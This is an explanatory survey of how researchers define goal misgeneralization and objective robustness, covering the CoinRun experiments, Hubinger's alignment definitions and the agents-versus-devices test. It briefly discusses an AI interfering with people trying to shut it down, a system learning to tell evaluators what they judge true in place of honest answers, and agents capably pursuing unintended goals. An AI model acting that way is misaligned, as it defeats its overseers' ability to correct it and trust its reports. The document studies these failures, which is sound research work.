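# Definitions of goal misgeneralization and objective robustness

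## What are these definitions trying to tell apart?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in situations unlike those in its training, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. In capability misgeneralization, the more familiar failure, the skills stop working and the system does nothing useful. The difference is easy to see in examples but hard to define. Since 2019 researchers have proposed several definitions, based variously on what a system does, what the best behavior would be, preferences, or what a neural network represents internally.

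Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, often a game. A reward function scores the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to score higher. The agent's policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. After training, the policy has to work in situations that may differ from those in training. Such a difference is called a distribution shift. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to handle the slightly different physics of the real world. The intended goal is whatever the designers want the agent to pursue. Most definitions take it to be the goal that the training reward encodes.

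### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels and can supply new ones as needed. With enough training, Cobbe and colleagues' agents played near-optimally on all levels.

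Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this game to produce a different kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the revised version of the 2021 paper. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin too and carried on to the end of the level. All ten training runs, each from a different random starting point, gave the same result.

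The reward function correctly rewarded only getting the coin, but on the training levels "go right" earned exactly the same reward as "get the coin". "Go right" is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behavior is similar to the intended goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. When two goals earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues think the agent ended up with "go right" because it was easier to learn.

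Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior, have long known about this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions are typically compatible with a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate a superficial version of the problem from a serious one. The superficial version includes the reward function that gives everything the same score, which makes any behavior optimal. In the serious version, two reward functions really differ, but the observed behavior is optimal under both. Anyone who watched a CoinRun agent only on its training levels would face this serious version, as would anyone who tried to define an agent's goal by what it did in training.

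### Counting the failures

Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agents were competent. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end. They counted capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the random-coin levels. The capability count therefore checks general competence, but does not directly measure what the agent can still do once the coin has moved.

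Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization helped further. This gives a policy only a small incentive to seek the coin. If a policy that ignores the coin still bumps into it by accident on half of the random levels, it loses about 1 percent of the reward available in training, and apparently that was enough to make a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect by scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training, after which agents went on to find coins anywhere. Still, 2 percent is not necessarily safe, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere can still come close to the best possible average reward in training.

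The accidental coins need a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it, and found that even the agents that had never trained with a random coin missed it less often than that. Taken at face value, the coin had some small pull on them. Two reruns suggest that the pull is slight or absent:

- Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent of the same design on 50,000 random-coin levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, against 55.50 percent for a crude baseline that moved right and jumped at random. They think the extra 3.63 points plausibly come from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They used a different baseline from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.
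- Shah and colleagues trained agents with another algorithm and then hid the coin from them at test time. The agents earned nearly the same reward as before.

The second comparison seems the more telling, since it holds the agent fixed and changes only whether the coin is visible.

### An agent that gets stuck

In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues show a capability failure in the same game. When they change the contrast of the image the agent receives, it can no longer play competently, and we aren't tempted to credit it with a new aim.

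Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order in a 3D world full of obstacles, and during training it could often follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this bot and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

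The competent failure was also worse. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, while following the wrong bot earned a large negative total. Koch and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence causes accidents, but an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can reach arbitrarily bad states, and greater skill makes this worse. The "bounded" harm from incompetence can still be large, since their example of an accident is a self-driving car that fails to brake.

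### "Capabilities generalize, the goal does not"

The usual summary of goal misgeneralization, that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", is older than the experiments. It comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which was describing a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Shah and colleagues dropped that assumption, since a system can go wrong in this way without any internal search. *Institutional AI* (2026) still repeats the summary almost word for word in its account of CoinRun.

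The same structure also appears outside video games. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider using feedback on a system's answers to train it to report what it believes. The system could learn to answer honestly or to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both policies receive perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest policy.

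As a definition, the slogan is incomplete. It doesn't explain "capability" or "goal", and it implicitly relies on a third term, "wrong". The CoinRun agent kept its ability to jump and dodge, but it never showed that it could look for a coin. Its goal might be to move right, or to reach a particular place. Langosco and colleagues mention walking toward a tall, left-facing wall as an alternative, although their further tests favored "move right". The goal is wrong only to someone who wanted coins. A usable definition would have to do four things.

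1. Exclude mere incompetence. Low reward is not enough, because the stuck agent has that too. But competence is always competence at something. Judged by the coin reward, the CoinRun agent plays the test levels badly; judged by "go right", it plays them well. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distribution shift. That is exact, though far more than one could expect of a real network, and it still depends on which utility function does the scoring. Shah and colleagues offer only a provisional account of capability and admit that the notion is "quite challenging" to define for neural networks.

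2. Specify what having a goal consists in. It is easy to be too generous here. If a system has a goal whenever some reward function makes its behavior optimal, then everything has one, and the agent stuck near the top of the map is superbly pursuing the goal of staying there. It is also easy to be too strict. A definition that required an explicit internal search would leave out CoinRun, unless someone showed that the agent carries out such a search.

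3. Specify relative to what the goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, leaving aside runs in which the red line blocked the way. They comment that this would be goal misgeneralization if the agent were meant to collect lines and not gems. Nothing in the training reward settles which it was, so here the standard has to come from what the designers had in mind. In other cases the reward itself departs from what the designers had in mind, and then the two standards give different answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, discusses goal misgeneralization alongside feedback that rewards the appearance of correctness instead of a finished task. An agent trained on such feedback may simply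 have learned what it was paid for. That is closer to specification gaming, in which a system scores highly on a flawed measure of success.

4. Yield a verdict that two observers can agree on. Even CoinRun is less settled than its status as the standard example suggests. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. When this helper saw the raw image, it called the expert 11.4 percent of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it saw only the agent's internal features, the figures were 6.1 and 13.4 percent, and its calls did not appear to depend on the coin's location. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, one observer can say that the agent has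 the wrong goal, and another that it lacks the skill of recognizing coins, and both would be describing the same run to the right. (The evidence is indirect. The helper did well by asking for help near ledges, where coins often lay, and so it may have left some information about the coin unused.)

### The change of name

Hubinger introduced the term "objective robustness" in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020). Koch and colleagues used it in the title of their 2021 paper and to describe the failure they had produced. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization". Koch, Langosco and their co-authors adopted it when they revised the paper, saying they wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and did not want two terms for one phenomenon.

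The first reason makes sense because "objective" in machine learning often means the function that training optimizes, so an "objective robustness failure" can sound like a defect in the reward function that the designers wrote. In CoinRun, that function was fine. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the system scores on its training reward. A system that exploits a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly.

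The revision was not quite complete, and one baseline in the 2022 paper is still labeled "fully objective nonrobust". Langosco and colleagues also had to clarify the new name in a footnote, because a "goal" in reinforcement learning can be simply a state that the agent has to reach, and they meant goal-directed behavior more broadly.

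## What did "objective robustness" mean, and does it separate goals from capabilities?

"Objective robustness" grew out of a division of robustness into two axes. Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the drop in a system's score when it leaves its training distribution. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) splits it into "capabilities" and "alignment". Capability misgeneralization is a failure on the first axis, and goal misgeneralization is a failure on the second. The idea came out of Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimization, to which Mikulik had contributed.

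If we treat robustness as a single axis, more of it is always better. That may not be true once we separate capabilities from objectives, because robust capabilities are only good if the objective is robust too. For some systems, we might prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik's example is an agent whose skills carry over to situations where people try to shut it down, and which could then interfere.

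Mikulik matched the two failures to what Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had called benign and malign failures in 2018. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it can't handle something unfamiliar. This can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but it doesn't systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system still acts intelligently, but in pursuit of an unintended goal. Christiano thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but he was more hopeful about eliminating malign ones.

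Christiano also warned that capability failures and goal failures are not always clearly distinct. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is a small capability failure in one component, but it causes a goal failure in the system as a whole, which now optimizes strongly for the wrong goal.

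A one-dimensional robustness score is easy to compute, since it is just the difference between two performance figures. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way yet to measure the two axes. A commenter, William_S, suggested one for capabilities:

1. Infer a reward function from what the system does in the new situations.
2. Train a fresh system until it does as well on that reward function as the original.
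3. Count the training steps this takes.

Sitting in a corner is quick to learn, so an agent stuck in one would probably score low, as it should. But an agent that thrashes at random might score high if the inferred reward function rewards that exact thrashing, which would take a fresh system a long time to reproduce. The measure's accuracy therefore depends on the inference in step 1.

### Hubinger's definitions

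In 2020 Hubinger proposed a set of definitions based on three objectives. The base objective is the one training optimizes, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the one a mesa-optimizer uses in its internal search. The behavioral objective is the one the system appears to be optimizing, judging from what it does. Hubinger and colleagues had defined the behavioral objective more formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover.

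| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with people |
| Outer alignment (of an objective) | All models that perform optimally on the objective, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
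| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even off the training distribution |
| Inner alignment (of a mesa-optimizer) | The optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |

Hubinger used the phrase "optimal policy for" to refer to what the agent would do if it never made mistakes.

Hubinger also drew a diagram of how the conditions support one another:

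- Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

An agent will avoid terrible actions if its behavioral objective is safe to optimize and it performs well on that objective. The behavioral objective will be safe if the base objective is good (outer alignment) and the behavioral objective agrees with it (objective robustness). A system trained to maximize paperclips fails at outer alignment because its base objective is bad. The CoinRun agent fails at objective robustness because the best way to "go right" ignores the coin.

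Inner alignment implies objective robustness. A mesa-optimizer chooses its actions according to its mesa-objective, so its behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, the behavioral objective should too. Objective robustness doesn't imply inner alignment, because only a system with an internal search can be inner aligned. A network that follows learned rules may behave just as the base objective requires without having a mesa-objective.

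Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed out that even the forward step needs the extra premise that the agent is capable enough for its behavior to match its mesa-objective after a distribution shift. A clumsy mesa-optimizer could have the right objective and still behave as if it had a different one. So the diagram relies on some competence at a step meant to concern only objectives.

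Koch and colleagues used the term a little differently from Hubinger, whose definition of objective robustness doesn't mention capabilities. In their paper, an objective robustness failure occurs when an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong objective". In Hubinger's terms, this is capability robustness without objective robustness. Rohin Shah used the term even more loosely when he summarized their paper in the Alignment Newsletter, listing "objective robustness", "inner alignment" and "mesa optimization" together as names for something readers had seen before.

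### How two axes become one

Koch and Langosco themselves argued in 2021 that these definitions don't cleanly separate the two failures. Their argument depends on which objective we use to measure competence. Hubinger used the behavioral objective, and the problem follows from that choice in four steps.

1. Every system has a behavioral objective. Hubinger and colleagues had accepted that this arguably includes bricks and bottle caps.
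2. If inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system behaves optimally, it returns an objective for which the observed behavior is optimal. There is always at least one of these, which gives 1 to whatever action the system in fact takes and 0 to all others. This is just the policy written out as a reward function.
3. "Perfect" inverse reinforcement learning has unlimited data about what the system does, including in new situations. The behavior is therefore optimal for the recovered objective there as well.
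4. Capability robustness means performing well on the behavioral objective in new situations. So every system has it, and none can lose it.

If we measure competence against the base objective instead, an incapable system does badly on that objective in new situations. But its behavior is still optimal for its behavioral objective, so the two objectives must differ, and every capability failure is also an objective failure.

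A small example shows both problems. An agent faces three rooms, one at a time, and in each it can go left, go right or stand still. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for each coin. Training uses only the first two rooms.

| Room | In training? | Way to the coin | Runner | Staller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Right | Goes right | Goes right |
| 2 | Yes | Right | Goes right | Goes right |
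| 3 | No | Left | Goes right | Stands still |

Intuitively, the runner has learned the wrong goal, while the staller's capabilities have failed in an unfamiliar room, so a good definition should put them in different categories.

First, score each agent on its own behavioral objective. For the runner, inverse reinforcement learning can return an objective that pays 1 for going right in any room. For the staller, it can return one that pays 1 for going right in rooms 1 and 2 and 1 for standing still in room 3. Each agent gets 3 out of 3, so both are capability robust. The optimal policy for either objective misses the coin in room 3, so neither agent is objective robust. (One could let the staller off because standing still does no harm. But that would sort the agents by how much damage they do, not by how competent they are.)

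If we score both on the base objective, each gets 2 out of 3 and fails in the new room, so neither is capability robust. Their behavioral objectives haven't changed, so neither is objective robust either. The runner and the staller are therefore classified the same way under either measure of competence. The runner's objective probably seems more like a goal because it is shorter to write down, but length isn't part of Hubinger's definitions.

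In the training rooms, the two agents behave identically, and so would a third agent that went on to find the coin in room 3. As Koch and Langosco put it, an objective inferred from those rooms alone would be underspecified and of no use for predicting what happens after a shift. With data from every room, we wouldn't need to infer the objective, because if we know what a system would do in every situation, we already know whether it is safe.

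Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They considered the bottle cap's objective "neither interesting nor useful", and expected a system that really searches for good actions to have a more meaningful one. They may well be right, but then the internal search makes the objective more meaningful, and the definition of capability robustness doesn't require a system to search.

### Allowing for mistakes

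The natural fix is to stop assuming that the system behaves optimally. If inverse reinforcement learning could correct for the system's biases, it would recover something closer to what the system is trying to do. A system could then fail at its own objective. For example, the staller could have collecting coins as its objective but freeze in unfamiliar rooms, which is the capability failure we were looking for.

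As Koch and Langosco say, however, it is very unclear what counts as a bias and what counts as a strange preference. The staller may like standing still in room 3. We can also apply the same correction to the runner, which may want coins but have a bias toward going right. On that reading, the standard example of a wrong goal becomes an example of incompetence. We can't tell from behavior alone which correction to make, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general.

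A better example appears in the comments under *2-D Robustness*, where someone asked whether there are capability failures that aren't also objective failures. The first answer was an image classifier that misidentifies a panda. This didn't settle much, since one can say the classifier failed at the objective of classifying pandas accurately. A second commenter suggested robots that plan by search. The designers write the reward function by hand, and in a new setting the robot does poorly because the search can't find a good plan. For instance, many planners improve a trajectory by small steps and get stuck if they start from a bad one.

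The distinction between goals and capabilities seems real to me here, in the ordinary engineering sense, because the reward function and the search are separate parts of the program and only the search has failed.

If we saw only the robot's behavior and assumed that it planned perfectly, we would infer a reward function different from the one in its program, and the distinction would disappear. The same commenter added that in practice we often have other evidence, such as how a model responds to fine-tuning or a different prompt. This is a fair reply to the claim that the distinction is meaningless, but it doesn't fix Hubinger's definitions, which mention no such evidence.

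### Kosoy's and Demski's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, found the definitions confusing and wanted them stated mathematically for at least one very simple model. Kosoy found it far from clear what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" is, or how well an agent must do to perform "well". The no-free-lunch theorems, which limit how well any learner can do across all possible problems, imply that no agent can do very well off-distribution unless we restrict what it may encounter.

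Kosoy also tested the claim that intent alignment and capability robustness imply impact alignment, using the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The impact is terrible, so if the claim holds and the intent is good, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but Kosoy could not say in what sense. The conclusion depends on which of the two readings of the behavioral objective we use. If we correct for mistakes, the researcher wanted safe AI and failed to get it, which is a capability failure, though an odd one in somebody so skilled. If we don't, the researcher's objective was to do what the researcher did, which implies that a well-meaning person had bad intentions.

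In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Demski found the same fault in the word "intent". The behavioral objective depends on what a system actually does, so intent alignment becomes a fact about the system's impact, and it is hard to see why we need both terms. Demski proposed two changes:

- Intent alignment would mean that the optimal policy for the mesa-objective is good for humans. Inner and outer alignment would then imply it directly.
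- "Inner robustness", performing well on the mesa-objective even off-distribution, would replace capability robustness.

This avoids the collapse, because we no longer infer the objective from the system's behavior, so the system can fail at it. If the staller contains a search for coins that breaks down in room 3, it lacks inner robustness. If the runner contains a search for ways to go right, it has inner robustness and the wrong mesa-objective. But the definitions now apply only to systems that have a mesa-objective, and we have to locate it to apply them.

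Koch agreed that intent shouldn't be purely behavioral but thought that defining it by a mesa-objective was too narrow. Neither Koch nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers, in the strict sense, to appear in practice. Koch argued that humans couldn't act intentionally if intentional behavior required a mesa-objective, and wanted a notion that also covers messier goals, made up of partly competing representations and heuristics. Demski answered that behavioral objectives are demanding too, since they also assume that we can summarize a policy by a function it optimizes. Behavioral objectives and mesa-objectives differ in whether the system itself reasons in terms of that function.

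Another participant tried to define "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning precisely, using a result by Amin and Singh. By that result, an experimenter who could put an agent in any environment and watch what it does could recover the agent's reward function, up to a change of scale and zero point, if the states and actions are finite and fixed and the agent behaves optimally. The participant first thought this defined the mesa-objective, then decided that it defined the behavioral objective instead. The two can differ because a mesa-optimizer can act against its own objective, as people who want to be happy often do.

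On the revised account, a system that pursues different things in different environments may fit only a constant reward function. That at least shows that the system has no single coherent goal, but it doesn't repair capability robustness, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward. The more useful suggestion was to choose a limited set of environments, run every possible experiment within it, and check whether a non-constant function fits. A system could then have a goal in some environments but none overall.

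### Asking only for acceptable behavior

Shah preferred not to divide the problem by objectives. Koch and Langosco call Hubinger's approach objective-focused and Shah's generalization-focused. In Shah's version, the first task is to get strong performance in normal situations (those in training), and the second is to get acceptable behavior in all situations. When Demski asked whether the approach began with Shah, Shah answered "probably", without much confidence, and mentioned giving a 2018 talk on the idea that "daemons are just distributional shift" ("daemon" was an earlier name for a mesa-optimizer). Shah also named two influences by other people, Mikulik's note and a piece called "Two guarantees", and said the second was arguably the real origin.

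Outer alignment is a weaker condition under this approach, because the base objective only has to reward the right behavior on the training distribution. The scores it would give elsewhere don't affect the trained model. Demski noticed that if objective robustness still means agreement with the base objective in new situations, the system needs information about those situations that training never supplied. Demski therefore suggested a looser definition, closer to Shah's view, in which the behavioral objective only has to generalize "acceptably".

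Capability and objective failures then become two ends of a spectrum. Shah expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. Koch and Langosco accepted that the boundary is fuzzy but thought the ends distinct enough to be worth naming. They granted that the CoinRun agents in their own experiment could be described as failing to learn the capability of pursuing the coin, but found it "more natural" to say that the agents learned to navigate levels well and acquired the wrong objective. This claim is modest and, given the collapse argument, reasonable.

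The weak point is the word "acceptable". Demski asked how Shah could define it without a notion of intent, and doubted that judging a system's reasoning would be any easier than extracting its mesa-objective. Shah replied that he didn't hope to avoid intent and was happy for "acceptable" to mean "trying to do what we want", so the definition still relies on goals. But he rejected the idea that a goal must be a simple utility function or the output of a particular neuron. He also saw a practical advantage in acceptability, since one can limit the requirement to inputs that are reasonably likely to occur, whereas a mesa-objective, as people normally use the term, has to apply to every input.

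### A formal version from 2026

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give a mathematical treatment that resembles Shah's approach. They describe what people want by a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$, which scores errors, a distribution $D$ of examples and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. They call these requirements "proxies", which has nothing to do with an agent's proxy goal. If $T$ is a distribution over requirements, the aim is to find a system $h$ that minimizes

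$$P_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\left[\,E_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\,\right],$$

the probability that it violates a randomly drawn requirement.

The main example is a self-driving car. One requirement can cover how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Once the car meets the first threshold, imitating routine driving better gets no extra credit, so it can't make up for collisions.

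The question is then whether success on the training requirements extends to others from $T$. To check this for an already trained system, one can draw new requirements and accept the system only if it passes all of them. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and we want to rule out a system that violates more than 5 percent of requirements by more than 0.1. By one of their theorems, 120 new requirements with 35 examples each are enough to keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a system to at most 5 percent. Mikulik's axes had no comparable test.

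This only partly matches Shah's approach. Both set a threshold for acceptable behavior, and the formal version involves no claims about a system's goals. But Shah wanted acceptable behavior in all situations, or at least all likely ones, while Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua bound how often a system violates requirements, and judge each requirement by its average loss. That average can be low even if the system occasionally fails catastrophically. They also draw the training requirements and the new ones from the same $T$. Individual requirements may involve very different situations, but the guarantee doesn't cover a shift that isn't represented in $T$. And they leave open, in general, how many training requirements a learner needs before success carries over to unseen ones.

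Their framework also doesn't separate goals from capabilities. If $T$ requires finding the coin in room 3, the runner and the staller violate that requirement equally, and otherwise both can pass.

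## Can a goal be defined as the best explanation of behavior?

Hubinger's definitions couldn't distinguish the runner from the staller because some reward function always fits a system's behavior perfectly. In the 2022 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues changed the test so that a policy counts as goal-directed only if a goal explains its behavior better than a description without a goal does.

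### The definition

They first define goal misgeneralization in prose. An agent trains on a reward function $R$, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent is still capable but now earns little reward because it seems to be pursuing a different reward function $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioral objective.

The formal version compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did and where it went. An "agent" explanation names a reward function $R$ that the system pursues. A "device" explanation names a fixed policy $d$ that the system simply executes. Each explanation has a prior $\eta$, which is its weight before anyone sees the behavior, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the trajectory if the explanation is true. Adding up all the explanations of each kind gives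 two mixtures:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

By their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it meets two conditions:

1. Its reward in the test environment is low.
2. $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories there.

A further formula estimates which goal the policy has:

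$$\eta_{\rm agt}(R\mid\tau)=\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R)\;p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}$$

This is the posterior over behavioral objectives, which gives more weight to reward functions that make the observed trajectory more likely. It accompanies the definition but isn't one of its conditions.

The definition gives no threshold for "low" reward, and "on average" could mean averaging the probabilities or their logarithms. The two averages can lead to different conclusions because a few short, easily predicted trajectories dominate an average of raw probabilities.

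### Agents and devices

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can explain a system by its physical workings or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. The mechanical description of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

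Their method gives agents and devices a prior probability of one half each. An agent takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the method averages over all error rates $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. A device is a table that lists a response to each thing the system might observe, also allowing for errors.

In the third room from the earlier example, the coin is on the left, the runner goes right and the staller stands still. Suppose an agent could have either of two goals, "get the coin" or "go right", with equal prior weight. If the goal is "go right", going right is the best action, and averaging over error rates gives it a probability of 1/2. If the goal is "get the coin", going right is one of two possible mistakes, each with a probability of 1/4. A device with no prior leaning toward any action takes each of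 the three actions with probability 1/3.

| Action in room 3 | Probability if the goal is the coin | Probability if the goal is "go right" | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner goes right | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/3 | Agent |
| Staller stands still | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | Device |

Both agents miss the coin, but only the runner meets the second condition of Definition 2.1. Under the posterior, the runner has a 2/3 chance of having the goal "go right" and a 1/3 chance of having the goal of getting the coin. Definition 2.1 separates the two agents, which Hubinger's definitions failed to do.

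The margins are small because a single action is very little evidence. The result also depends on which goals are listed. If we add "stand still" as a third goal with equal weight, the agent mixture gives each action a probability of exactly 1/3. This ties with the device mixture for both systems, so the comparison no longer distinguishes them. Longer trajectories help because each goal is then tested against many actions, but someone still has to choose which goals to list.

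Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a gridworld, with four colored balloons as the possible goals. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent mixture explained its movement better than the device mixture did. The same was true when the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. When the triangle turned each time it met a wall, the device mixture was the much better explanation. Orseau and colleagues concede that one might be tempted to say this triangle "wants to avoid walls", but think a simple reactive rule describes it better. That may be right, but the test couldn't have shown otherwise, because avoiding walls wasn't among the four possible goals.

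### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues checked Definition 2.1 on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were every accessible square, plus the square currently marked as the goal, wherever it happened to be. A device could see only what kind of cell lay directly in front of it. They scripted four types of trajectory, each from a random starting square:

- **In-distribution.** The goal is where it was in training, and the policy takes the shortest path to it.
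- **Goal misgeneralization.** The goal has moved, but the policy takes the shortest path to the old position.
- **Capability failure.** The goal hasn't moved, but the policy has memorized only one route from one starting square. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it stumbles on that route, which it then follows to the goal.
- **Robust.** The goal has moved, and the policy takes the shortest path to the new position.

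| Trajectory type | $-\log p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the two middle columns means a better explanation. Since agents and devices start out equally likely, the difference between the two numbers gives the odds. For goal misgeneralization, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. Orseau and colleagues used natural logarithms, so the trajectory is $e^{15.9}$ (about 8 million) times as probable under the agent mixture. A probability of 0.9999 would mean odds of only 10,000 to 1, so the last column is probably cut off at four digits. For the capability failure, a probability of 0.0674 means odds of about 14 to 1 in favor of a device.

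The device mixture won by those 14-to-1 odds because the agent mixture did slightly worse, not because a device explained the behavior. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost exactly the device figure, so the device mixture did no better than chance. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result with 100 random moves, where chance gives 138.6, the device mixture scored 141.6 and the agent mixture scored 144.1.

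The formula classifies all four trajectories correctly, but the test was easy. Nobody trained a policy for it. The three goal-directed trajectories were shortest paths by construction and the fourth was mostly random, so the formula only had to distinguish shortest paths from a random walk. A policy that walked straight into a corner and stayed there would have been harder to classify, because the corner is on the list of possible goals.

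The misgeneralizing and robust policies both come out as agents with near certainty. Only the low reward tells them apart.

### An agent that dies on the way to the coin

The prose definition requires that $R'$ differ from $R$, but Definition 2.1 omits this condition and relies on low reward instead. A goal-directed agent can have the right goal and still earn a low reward, so low reward doesn't establish that the agent's goal is wrong.

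Suppose a CoinRun agent sees the coin on a side platform, leaves its usual route to get it, and runs into a monster just before reaching it, so it receives zero reward. The detour is hard to explain unless the agent's goal is to get the coin, so $p_{\rm agt}$ should exceed $p_{\rm dev}$. Under Definition 2.1, this is therefore goal misgeneralization, even though the agent was pursuing the goal its designers intended.

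The same result holds numerically in the gridworld. If the robust trajectory ends one square short of the goal, the reward drops from 1 to 0, but the odds in favor of an agent, originally about 500 million to 1, barely change. The trajectory therefore goes from a clear example of correct generalization to a case of goal misgeneralization.

The prose definition excludes the dying agent because its goal is the intended one. Langosco and colleagues also excluded it in the CoinRun experiment, where they counted such deaths as capability failures. Only the formula includes it, because it omits the requirement that the two goals differ. This looks like an oversight, but the same omission appears elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues' slides describe a policy that is capable and goal-directed, "Yet it still fails!" Shah and colleagues also summarize the definition as goal-directed behavior with low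 reward, though they add their own condition that the model be capable of the intended goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) does keep the requirement that the goals differ.

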